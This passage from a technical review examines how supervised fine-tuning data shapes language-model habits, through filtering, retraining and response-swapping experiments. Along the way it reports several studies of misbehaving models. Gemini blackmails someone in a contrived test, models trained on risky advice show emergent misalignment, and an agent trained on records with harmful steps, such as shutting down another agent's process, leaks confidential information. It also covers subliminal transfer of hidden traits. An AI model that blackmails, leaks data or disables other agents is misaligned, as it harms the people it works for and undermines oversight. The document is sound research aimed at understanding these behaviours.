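GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, to test whether a trained classifier uses that pattern. The rule is used to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns for two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

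| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop after removal (points) | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT only |
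| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, so dataset statistics alone could not have predicted this difference. One pattern that only BERT used combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. On the same 78 edited examples, BERT's probabilities clearly fell, while RoBERTa's barely changed.

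The result for the pattern with the highest odds ratio is less clear. The pattern may well affect the model, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation. They had only 27 edited examples for it, and the average drop of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which passed the test with 421 examples. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

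On two collections of film reviews, the method found strong correlations with words such as "terrible" but confirmed none of them. This is a useful check against false alarms, but the classifier may still use such words. The edits had to keep the review negative, so other negative words probably led the classifier to the same prediction.

The team also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a preference dataset, but without the model test. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Many of those prompts should be refused, so this correlation may reflect the intended task.

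A full run of this method on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees, so an auditor could afford to use it alongside an SAE. Its rules can express length, layout and exact words, but not tone or topic, so it would easily find "I hope it is correct" but would probably miss formal vocabulary.

### Ranking what an audit finds

Sorting correlations by frequency or NPMI is therefore a poor way to predict which ones a model will learn. Tülu 3 learned its stock ending from more than 100,000 examples, but its false claims about who made other models probably come from about 80 examples. An auditor can improve the ranking with a few extra measurements.

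Counterexamples are the easiest to count. If a trigger appears in 5,000 prompts, a few hundred counterexamples would make the correlation less worrying, even if its NPMI hardly changed.

Listing the other features that separate the same examples also helps, because testing only one could lead to the wrong conclusion that the dataset has no spurious correlation. Obvious features present throughout a text, such as its language, are good first guesses.

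With an open model, the auditor can also sample responses from the checkpoint before SFT and measure how often the response feature already follows the trigger. Features that rarely followed the trigger before training but consistently follow it in the data belong near the top of the list. Those that were already common should stay on the list, because fine-tuning can strengthen an existing tendency. No one has tested this combined ranking on a real mixture.

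### From small tasks to a real mixture

Most of these experiments ask a model for a label or a short answer, while a chatbot writes whole paragraphs and can follow a correlation only partly. The feature-strength researchers also trained some models to respond cheerfully to one class and gloomily to the other. When one feature was much stronger than the other, these models followed the same feature as the classifiers, whether they were trained with SFT or DPO. But probes and fine-tuned models agreed less when six features competed instead of two, and a mixture such as Dolci has thousands of competing features.

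Planted correlations are also unusually clean. Wichers and colleagues added tags naming the topics of each review, which made the link to ambiance easier to learn, although their method also worked without the tags. Shaib and colleagues gave each type of fact its own sentence structure, with no exceptions. Their OLMo 2 models then completed over 90% of facts correctly in the familiar structure, but only 40% to 51% in a structure taken from another type. The 13-billion-parameter model lost as much accuracy as the 1-billion-parameter one. Real training mixtures contain exceptions and paraphrases that would weaken such a link, so an accidental correlation of the same kind would probably cause smaller losses.

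## Removing or rebalancing the suspected data and retraining

Unless researchers planted a correlation themselves, they don't know for certain which training examples carry it. They can test the examples they suspect by changing them and retraining from the same starting model. Such tests have confirmed the source of some narrow habits in Tülu 3, but removing data from Olmo 3's training set mostly failed to remove broad habits.

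### What to change and what to compare it with

A researcher can delete the suspected examples, edit their responses or add counterexamples. Deleting the examples shows whether the behaviour depends on them. Editing keeps the prompts and the number of examples the same, as when Murray and colleagues cut "I hope it is correct" from math solutions. Adding counterexamples leaves the original data in place and shows whether the model can learn when the behaviour shouldn't apply.

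Deletion also makes the dataset smaller, so the model takes fewer training steps and stays closer to its starting point, which can weaken everything it learns in SFT. The right comparison is therefore a model trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses after training on the full data, 30% after targeted removal and 32% after random removal, the choice of examples explains only two points of the ten-point drop.

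Removing the same number of random examples controls for how many examples were removed, but not for their topic or length. Suspected examples often come from one component of the training data and have similar lengths, so deleting them also changes the mix of topics and the number of tokens. A stricter control would remove random examples of similar length from the same components.

Chance differences between training runs are another problem. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of attribution methods, reduces them by pairing runs with and without a given example. Both runs use the same starting weights and the same batches, except that the batch missing the example has seven examples instead of eight. The study then averages the results over several random seeds.

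Few teams can afford this for a chatbot. One SFT run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 costs about $400, so testing seven behaviours with four ways of selecting examples and two removal sizes would take 56 runs and cost about $22,000. Repeating each run with three seeds would bring the total to about $67,000, not counting random controls. Researchers therefore run each condition once, use a cheaper form of training, or test only a few behaviours.

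### About 250 examples and a habit of denial

CoCoNot, part of Tülu 3's training data, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject false premises and push back against the user. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 tends to answer questions in this format with a denial even when the person did invent the thing. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not invent it.

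Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these false-invention examples. They also varied how many examples they added in which the claim was true and the response simply answered the question. Removing false-invention examples made the models deny true claims less often, as did adding true ones. All the models still rejected over 90% of false claims, so the improvement did not come from a general loss of the ability to disagree.

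The original examples fit two rules: "deny the claim if it is false" and "deny the claim if the question asks when someone invented something". Deleting these examples weakens the evidence for both rules. Adding examples in which the person did invent the thing contradicts only the second, unwanted rule, so it is safer when the original examples teach something useful.

In another set of runs, the team varied the false-invention examples again, with and without the rest of CoCoNot in the mixture. Models trained without the rest of CoCoNot had a lower background rate of denying true claims, so the other prompts, about 10,750 of them, had contributed to the habit even though they don't ask about false inventions. An auditor who searched only for the invention format would have found only part of the cause.

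Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets interact. That could mean that both datasets push the model in the same direction, or that one changes how much the model learns from the other. The invented denial rates below show the difference.

| Training data | No false-invention examples | 250 false-invention examples |
|---|---|---|
| With the rest of CoCoNot | 15% | 55% |
| Without it, if the effects simply add up | 5% | 45% |
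| Without it, if CoCoNot strengthens the effect of the examples | 5% | 15% |

A lower background rate is consistent with both of the last two rows. There is an interaction in the stricter sense only if the 250 examples raise the denial rate by a different amount when CoCoNot is absent. Either way, testing one component in isolation would misestimate the size of its effect in the full mixture.

### Filtering Olmo 3's training data

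Most behaviours don't have an obvious set of 250 examples behind them. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which tests whether attribution methods can find the responsible examples. They chose seven behaviours that had become more common after SFT:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
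- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

To save money, they trained on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Dolci SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The sample kept the proportions of the categories but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and used LoRA with rank 64, so the update to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this trains about 524,000 values instead of 16.8 million.

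### Four ways to choose the examples

The team compared four training data attribution methods, which score examples by how much they seem to contribute to a behaviour. The simplest used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge to read each example and score it from −5 to 5 against a description of the behaviour. The team instructed it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference, hedging and a failure to question false premises. These signals have little to do with some of the behaviours, such as using bold text.

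For the probe, the team had the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that showed the opposite. They trained a logistic regression to separate the two kinds by their activations. Each training example x then received the score

s(x) = wᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the average activation over the example, μ is the average over the whole dataset, and w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1.

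The activation method, adapted from Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, compares the model before and after SFT. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations of the two versions on the same text. The team averaged h₁ − h₀ over prompts that elicit the behaviour, which gives a direction v. The score is

s(x) = vᵀ(h₁(x) − h₀(x)) / |v|

An example scores highly if training changed the model's activations on it in the same direction as on the prompts that elicit the behaviour.

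The fourth method, EK-FAC, is an approximation to influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the influence of an example z on a behaviour as

I(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the model's average log-probability of responses that show the behaviour, and L(z) is the training loss on the example z. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest. H describes how the gradient of the total loss changes with the model's weights. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight in training will make the behaviour more likely.

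For a model with 7 billion weights, the curvature matrix H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC approximates H one layer at a time, replacing each layer's part with two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. Even with an exact H, the formula would only predict the effect of a tiny change in how much one example counts in training. Deleting thousands of examples at once is a much larger change, so the prediction may fail.

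### A test with a known answer

The team first tested the methods on data where they knew which examples caused the bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. The team then retrained the model and had GPT-4o judge 100 answers to each of eight questions.

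| Examples removed | Share of the financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| All financial examples, using the known labels | 100% | 0% |

Random removal left the proportion of risky advice almost unchanged, yet misaligned answers fell by nearly five points. Without this control, EK-FAC would seem to have removed a third of the misalignment. Its advantage over random removal is only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also removed slightly more financial examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less, so the number of bad examples removed doesn't fully predict how much misalignment falls.

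*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that filtering the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment. It also reports that simple filtering by an activation direction sometimes failed completely when the dataset had little to do with the behaviour, as with the math problems in GSM8K.

These successes show that the better methods can find obviously bad examples. The task is much easier than auditing a real mixture, because half of the training data caused the problem and the team removed half of the data.

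### What filtering did to the seven behaviours

Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples from the real mixture, retrained, and tested each model on 100 questions per behaviour. When they removed 10%, no method convincingly beat random removal on any behaviour except refusal. Removing 25% had little more effect on most behaviours. For presenting both sides, they also removed the judge's top examples in successive steps. This reduced the behaviour, but removing random examples reduced it just as fast.

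The team removed 2,500 examples to target the phrase "your feelings are valid", but the retrained model still validated feelings as often as before. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and only about 300 contain the word "feeling". It would be worth running a text search to check that none of the 50 remained, because a judge instructed to ignore the topic could have missed some.

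Filtering with the probe sharply reduced references to ethical frameworks, but the training run had failed. The resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too, and had barely become an assistant. An auditor who measured only the target behaviour would have wrongly credited the filter with the reduction.

The tests could also have missed a small effect of filtering, so the results are only weak evidence against one, though they are good evidence against a large effect. If a behaviour occurs in about half of the answers, two models tested on 100 questions each have to differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. Using the same questions for both models lowers this threshold somewhat, but differences between training runs add noise.

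### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee then trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway. A model with no political conversations in its SFT data leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions. Bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

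The team concludes that these behaviours may not come from a small, separate group of examples. They favour the explanation that the mid-trained model already associates the behaviours with being an assistant, and that almost any SFT data makes it act like an assistant more consistently.

On the team's prompts, 14.5% of the mid-trained model's responses were usable answers from an assistant, compared with 49% after their SFT. Suppose 60% of usable answers present both sides, before and after SFT, and other responses never do. Two-sided answers would then rise from about 9% to 29% of all responses, even though no training example had taught the model to present both sides. Removing examples that present both sides would have little effect, because the remaining examples would still teach the model to act as an assistant.

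Two further tests support this account. In the first, the team started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its training data, or counted only its usable answers. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the SFT model. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weaker after training on code. In the second test, the team cut off the released SFT model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It produced most of the behaviours, but validating feelings and refusal seemed to be new to the SFT model.

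Refusal is therefore the clearest case of a behaviour that SFT taught. When the team added the top 25% of examples found by the probe or judge to the coding data, refusal returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is evidence that those examples cause refusal. Adding a random quarter of the mixture instead would be a useful control, because it would also contain some refusals.

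### The bold text puzzle

The team deleted every double asterisk, the Markdown code for bold, from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Bold text should be one of the easiest behaviours to change, because a program can find it exactly.

That is hard to reconcile with the SFT objective, which should teach a model to use bold about as often as its training responses do. It also contrasts with the DPO experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, in which removing formatting tokens was among the most effective remedies. The explanation may be that the edited examples were too unlike the test questions. A model might learn to write plain answers to coding problems but keep using bold for advice.

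A commenter on the post reported that, in a quick replication done with Claude, removing bold from "the right data" helped, but removing it from the coding data alone did not. The commenter understood Rosser and Lee to have edited only the coding data, but their post refers to the training data in general.

The replication also found more bold text before SFT. Rosser and Lee had measured it in 29% of answers before SFT and 96% after. With a chat template, the layout that marks the user's and assistant's turns, the commenter found it in 69% before SFT. If that figure is right, SFT accounts for a rise of 27 points instead of 67. That would fit the idea that the mid-trained model already tended to use bold text and needed only a cue to act as an assistant. But the commenter's questions may have differed from the original ones, and the commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle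 ways. Until someone repeats the test with the same prompts and data, the replication is weak evidence that bold text can't be removed.

### A cheap substitute for full training

The broader objection is that the experiment differs from real SFT. The released Olmo 3 model after SFT gave usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as the team's version. The team's version did learn the format of a reasoning response, as 97.6% of its responses had a single clean break between reasoning and answer, up from 35.2% before training. But a short run on 1% of the data may mostly bring out existing behaviours, while full SFT has more opportunity to teach new ones.

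The difference could also have the opposite effect. The full dataset has about a hundred times as many examples, so a behaviour that depends on many similar examples might survive filtering even more easily. Settling this would require a few full-scale runs.

Olmo 3 is also an awkward starting model for this test, as another commenter noted and the authors agreed, because its mid-training data includes Tülu 3 and a large amount of written-out reasoning. The authors had already repeated some of the experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training, where only 0.6% of responses were usable. That checkpoint needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, which then showed mostly the same behaviours.

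Filtering worked somewhat better when training started from this earlier checkpoint, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow subject also left a larger gap in assistant-like behaviour than it had after mid-training. We would expect both changes if mid-training had supplied part of the behaviour. However, models that scored lower on the target behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the apparent gain from filtering may have come from worse training.

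The rerun covered only two behaviours and doesn't rule out another explanation, that SFT teaches the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data. In the comments, one researcher suggested that the features that bring out a persona are scattered through the text in ways people can't interpret, and an author called this reasonable for SFT. Under either explanation, removing 10% of the examples would do little. The authors also agreed that their findings don't apply to filtering pretraining data, though their title might be read as including it.

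### Bad rankings or weak deletions?

Filtering can also fail because the attribution method picked the wrong examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the pretraining examples ranked highest by influence functions were relevant on average but didn't always have the property in question. Some may instead share another feature with the test prompt that merely occurs alongside that property, so attribution can itself be affected by spurious correlations. More elaborate methods don't reliably help. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard keyword search, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

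Luo and colleagues tested whether the ranking or the deletion was at fault. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples from a Tülu 3 mixture, always in the same order. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They took 1,600 examples from each end of the EK-FAC ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses.

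Deleting selected examples or giving them extra weight had small, inconsistent effects that did not reliably beat making the same changes to random examples. Abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Doubling the number of deleted examples to 3,200 didn't produce a clear trend.

Rewriting had a much larger effect. Replacing the responses in the bottom-ranked examples with ones that declined to answer raised OLMo 2 7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 63.3%. Rewriting random examples in the same way raised it only to 50.2%. EK-FAC had therefore found prompts that were efficient for teaching abstention. This doesn't show that the original responses had taught the model when to abstain, because the rewritten responses added 1,600 new demonstrations of abstention.

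The team's results on harmful requests seem to contradict Rosser and Lee. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses such requests. Deleting the 1,600 examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.825. Deleting random examples instead lowered it slightly more, to 0.806.

The amount of remaining data may explain the difference. Components about refusals and requests that need care make up about 12% of the original Tülu 3 mixture. A 64,000-example sample with the same composition would have about 7,500 of these, so deleting 1,600 would leave most of them. Rosser and Lee removed a share of their data four to ten times as large, and their best results for refusal came from probes and judges rather than EK-FAC.

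Other research suggests that filtering can affect refusal. *DataShield* (2026) describes tests on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two older instruction datasets. Fine-tuning on them can weaken a model's existing refusals. Removing the 20% of examples that seemed most damaging made the fine-tuned models safer. The need for filtering depended heavily on the model. Training on the full Alpaca data caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5.

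### Narrow and broad behaviours

The retraining tests succeed more often when a behaviour is narrow, meaning that it occurs in response to a particular kind of prompt or takes a particular form.

| Behaviour | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3 | Phrase deleted from responses | Phrase never appeared |
| Denying true inventions in Tülu 3 | False-invention examples removed, or true ones added | Fewer denials |
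| Harmful compliance with format instructions in OLMo 2 | 30,000 preference pairs removed | 63% fewer harmful responses |
| Refusal in Olmo 3 | Top 10% or 25% removed | Clearly less refusal than after random removal |
| "Your feelings are valid" in Olmo 3 | Top 10% removed | No better than random removal |
| Presenting both sides in Olmo 3 | Top 10% or 25% removed | No better than random removal |

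The two groups differ in other ways too. Murray and colleagues chose habits whose training examples they could already identify, while Rosser and Lee had to rely on scores. The OLMo 2 result comes from DPO instead of SFT. A fair comparison would apply the same training and the same selection method to narrow and broad behaviours in one model.

Narrowness alone doesn't explain every result. Validating feelings involves a recognizable phrase and kind of prompt, yet filtering failed after mid-training. The fan-fiction habit that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci was narrower still, but removing its whole cluster from the preference data didn't eliminate it, probably because the SFT data contained more of the same stories. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data also often works surprisingly poorly for safety-related traits.

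A better predictor may be how much support for the behaviour remains after the deletion. The starting model seems to have ended its solutions with "I hope it is correct" only after SFT taught it to, and the phrase occurred in one identifiable group of examples. A habit of presenting both sides, by contrast, can come from earlier training and from thousands of ordinary answers. An auditor can check for both sources before retraining by sampling the starting model in a chat format and searching the rest of the mixture for the same response feature.

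## Swapping responses to separate rival explanations

A model can learn a behaviour from its training data and keep it even when retrained without the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found this in Gemini, which tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. After the team removed such responses from the SFT data, the retrained model still showed similar behaviour.

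SFT was a reasonable place to look for the source. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind reported training the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, without reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the released ones in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The result surprised the team, which does not claim that it holds for other model families.

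### Why deleting the examples might fail

The team lists seven hypotheses, which fall into five groups:

- The filter catches clear examples but misses mild ones, and the model generalizes from those to the full behaviour.
- The responses carry traces of the model that wrote them. A model with the same starting weights can pick up its traits from these traces, even if the text is about something else (subliminal learning).
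- The model learns what kind of assistant would write all of these responses, and that kind of assistant also has the trait. It may have met the character in pretraining, or it may infer it from the SFT data alone.
- The prompts are at fault. They may not cover the situations in which the trait appears, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining. Or certain prompts, such as a large set of trick questions, may have odd effects however good the responses are.
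- Pretraining fixed the trait, and any SFT data would produce an assistant that has it.

The persona explanation draws on work at Anthropic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines the one it plays as the assistant. On this view, each training pair is evidence about that character. For example, a model trained to use outdated bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. Deleting answers about the United States from the training data would not help if the bird names stayed.

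### Keeping the prompts and changing the teacher

To separate these explanations, the team compares Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3. The two differ in their pretrained model, prompts and responses, and only Gemini 3 Flash shows the traits after SFT. The team trains the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on Olmo 3's prompts, paired with either the responses from Olmo 3's data or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

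| Explanation | Olmo 3's prompts and responses | Olmo 3's prompts, Gemini's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Trait disappears | Trait stays |
| Subliminal learning | Trait disappears | Trait stays if teacher and student share starting weights |
| Persona inferred from responses | Trait disappears | Trait stays |
| Harmful prompts in Gemini's data | Trait disappears | Trait disappears |
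| Situations missing from the prompts | Trait stays only if Olmo 3's prompts also lack them | Trait stays only if Olmo 3's prompts also lack them |
| Pretraining | Trait stays | Trait stays |

If the responses turn out to matter, the team can use Gemini's for some prompts and Olmo 3's for the rest, then retrain the model to see which responses cause the trait.

Deletion can't answer that question when many parts of the data could each teach the trait alone. If ten groups of examples could do so, deleting any one leaves nine that still teach the trait, so no group appears responsible. Deleting all ten might leave too little data to train a usable assistant. Swapping lets the team replace the responses in one group or all ten while keeping the prompts and the number of examples the same. A swap also changes the model more than a deletion does, so its effect is easier to measure.

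### Three traits on 10,000 prompts

The team ran this comparison on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and measured three traits. For date confusion, they gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026 and measured the share of responses that express doubt that it is 2026. Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived test. Negative emotion is rated from 0 to 10 after a user has repeatedly told the model it is wrong.

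Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not after training on Olmo 3's, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same both times, so the responses must explain most of the difference. The team also tried Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers. The student's scores broadly followed the teacher's, though the student consistently showed less date confusion and more blackmail.

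Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own prompts with Olmo 3's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The cause could be gaps in Gemini's prompts or frustrated responses that Gemini gives only to those prompts, but the team did not test which. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because Gemini scored clearly higher than Olmo 3 after both had trained on Olmo 3's data.

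These results show that pretraining alone is not enough to cause date confusion or blackmail, and that the choice of prompts is unlikely to be the cause. They are also evidence against subliminal learning in its usual form, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. The three traits respond differently to the same changes, which is hard to reconcile with a single "Gemini" character learned in pretraining. Mild examples could still explain the traits, as could a character that the model infers from the responses.

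The blackmail result needs more caution than the date result. Olmo 3 almost never notices the opportunity to blackmail, so its low score may reflect limited ability. Gemini also noticed the opportunity slightly less often when trained on Olmo 3's data than when trained on data from other teachers. But its blackmail rate was still the lowest when counting only the runs in which it noticed, so ability can't explain the whole difference.

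### Swapping and dropping small sets

The team then mixed the two sets of responses. When it chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail.

The team next chose prompts by content. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo 3's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo 3's for the rest produced date confusion, while doing the reverse removed it. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts on which either model role-played. But dropping either set of prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

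Google DeepMind calls these sets both sufficient and necessary. They are sufficient because Gemini's responses to about 7% of the prompts were enough to produce date confusion. But "necessary" is misleading, because the trait survived when those responses were removed. The student lost it only when it trained on Olmo 3's responses to the same prompts instead. If Olmo 3's responses had been neutral, swapping them in would have had about as little effect as dropping Gemini's. They must therefore have worked as counterexamples, much like the true inventions that Murray and colleagues added to Tülu 3's data.

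A simple model reproduces this pattern. Let A be a character who doubts the date and B one who accepts it. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ adds up:

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, A) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, B)]

Deleting an example removes its term from the sum, while swapping the response can reverse the term's sign. In the invented figures below, the sum starts at zero. The date prompts contribute +3 in total with Gemini's responses and −3 with Olmo 3's, and the other prompts contribute +2 or −2. The last column shows the sum converted to a probability of showing the trait.

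| Responses to date prompts | Responses to other prompts | Sum | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 5 | 99% |
| Dropped | Gemini | 2 | 88% |
| Olmo 3 | Gemini | −1 | 27% |
| Gemini | Olmo 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Dropped | Olmo 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 | −5 | 1% |

The sums would be the same if A and B were only stronger and weaker tendencies to question dates, with no character behind them. The swaps therefore don't distinguish between persona inference and mild examples as explanations, and the team leaves the question open.

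The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play. This explanation is less convincing than the link between dates and date confusion, because almost every set of responses the team swapped changed the blackmail rate. Even swapping the responses to just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or Olmo 3 had refused changed it. For date confusion, none of the other sets had more effect than their size would predict. The team mostly guessed which sets to try, so other small sets might work equally well.

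*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar gap between deleting harmful content and generating new data. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. Some records included harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

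| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| New harmless records from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| New harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the harmful records, so the drop from 24.6% to 15.5% did not come from a change of teacher. Something in the remaining steps, perhaps the wording or the order of the tool calls, still produced the tendency. Each rate comes from 1,000 samples of a single prompt, so it is precise for that scenario but may not hold for others.

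### Subliminal learning

In these experiments, the remaining examples might still contain faint signs of the trait that a careful reader could find. In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues, a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no recognizable sign of it. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only outputs that consist entirely of properly formatted numbers. A student model with the same starting weights trains on these lists without the instruction, and afterwards names owls as its favourite animal more often.

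Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the effect is real but varies by model and trait. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary lists. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favoured them. A simple classifier could barely distinguish lists from a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53.

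Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can transmit a preference. They measure how the instruction shifts the teacher's activations h, averaged over prompts x:

v = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the team blocked this direction while the teacher wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The direction affects both what a model says about animals and which numbers it chooses, but the effect on numbers is specific to that model, which explains why the trait rarely passes between different models. Steering Olmo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

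It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary SFT. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. Other researchers have since produced the effect when training all the weights, by tuning the learning rate and using up to a million examples. A large mixture could supply that many examples, but they would not all come from one teacher with one hidden instruction.

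### Counting differences in the numbers

An auditor can sometimes detect that a hidden trait has changed the data without learning what the trait is. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) compared the output of teachers with and without a trait, looking for any character that was more common at a given position. They required the difference to appear in both halves of the data. With over 12,000 answers in each half, they could measure shifts too small to notice in a single list. For instance, a teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a neutral teacher, a difference that would not lead anyone to suspect slugs.

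Removing the difference did not remove the trait either. When Kim and Choi stopped the slug teacher from writing 8 in second place, it began to overuse 3 in third place. In 102 of the 192 combinations of model, trait and output format they tried, a new difference appeared after they blocked the original one. Neutral teachers never showed this pattern in 24 control runs.

The size of the visible difference also poorly predicted what a student would learn. Under the broadest ban, 81% of the difference in character frequencies between raven and snail teachers remained, but students picked up only a quarter as much of the trait. Equalizing the average size of the teachers' numbers had no effect on transfer.

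Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recover the hidden instruction without counting anything. Their method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt s under which an untrained model best predicts the responses. If s* is the instruction that the teacher received, the expected loss is

L(s) = constant + average of KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) )

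The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match, so no prompt can fit better than s*. Searching all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE first optimizes a list of numbers in place of the prompt. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

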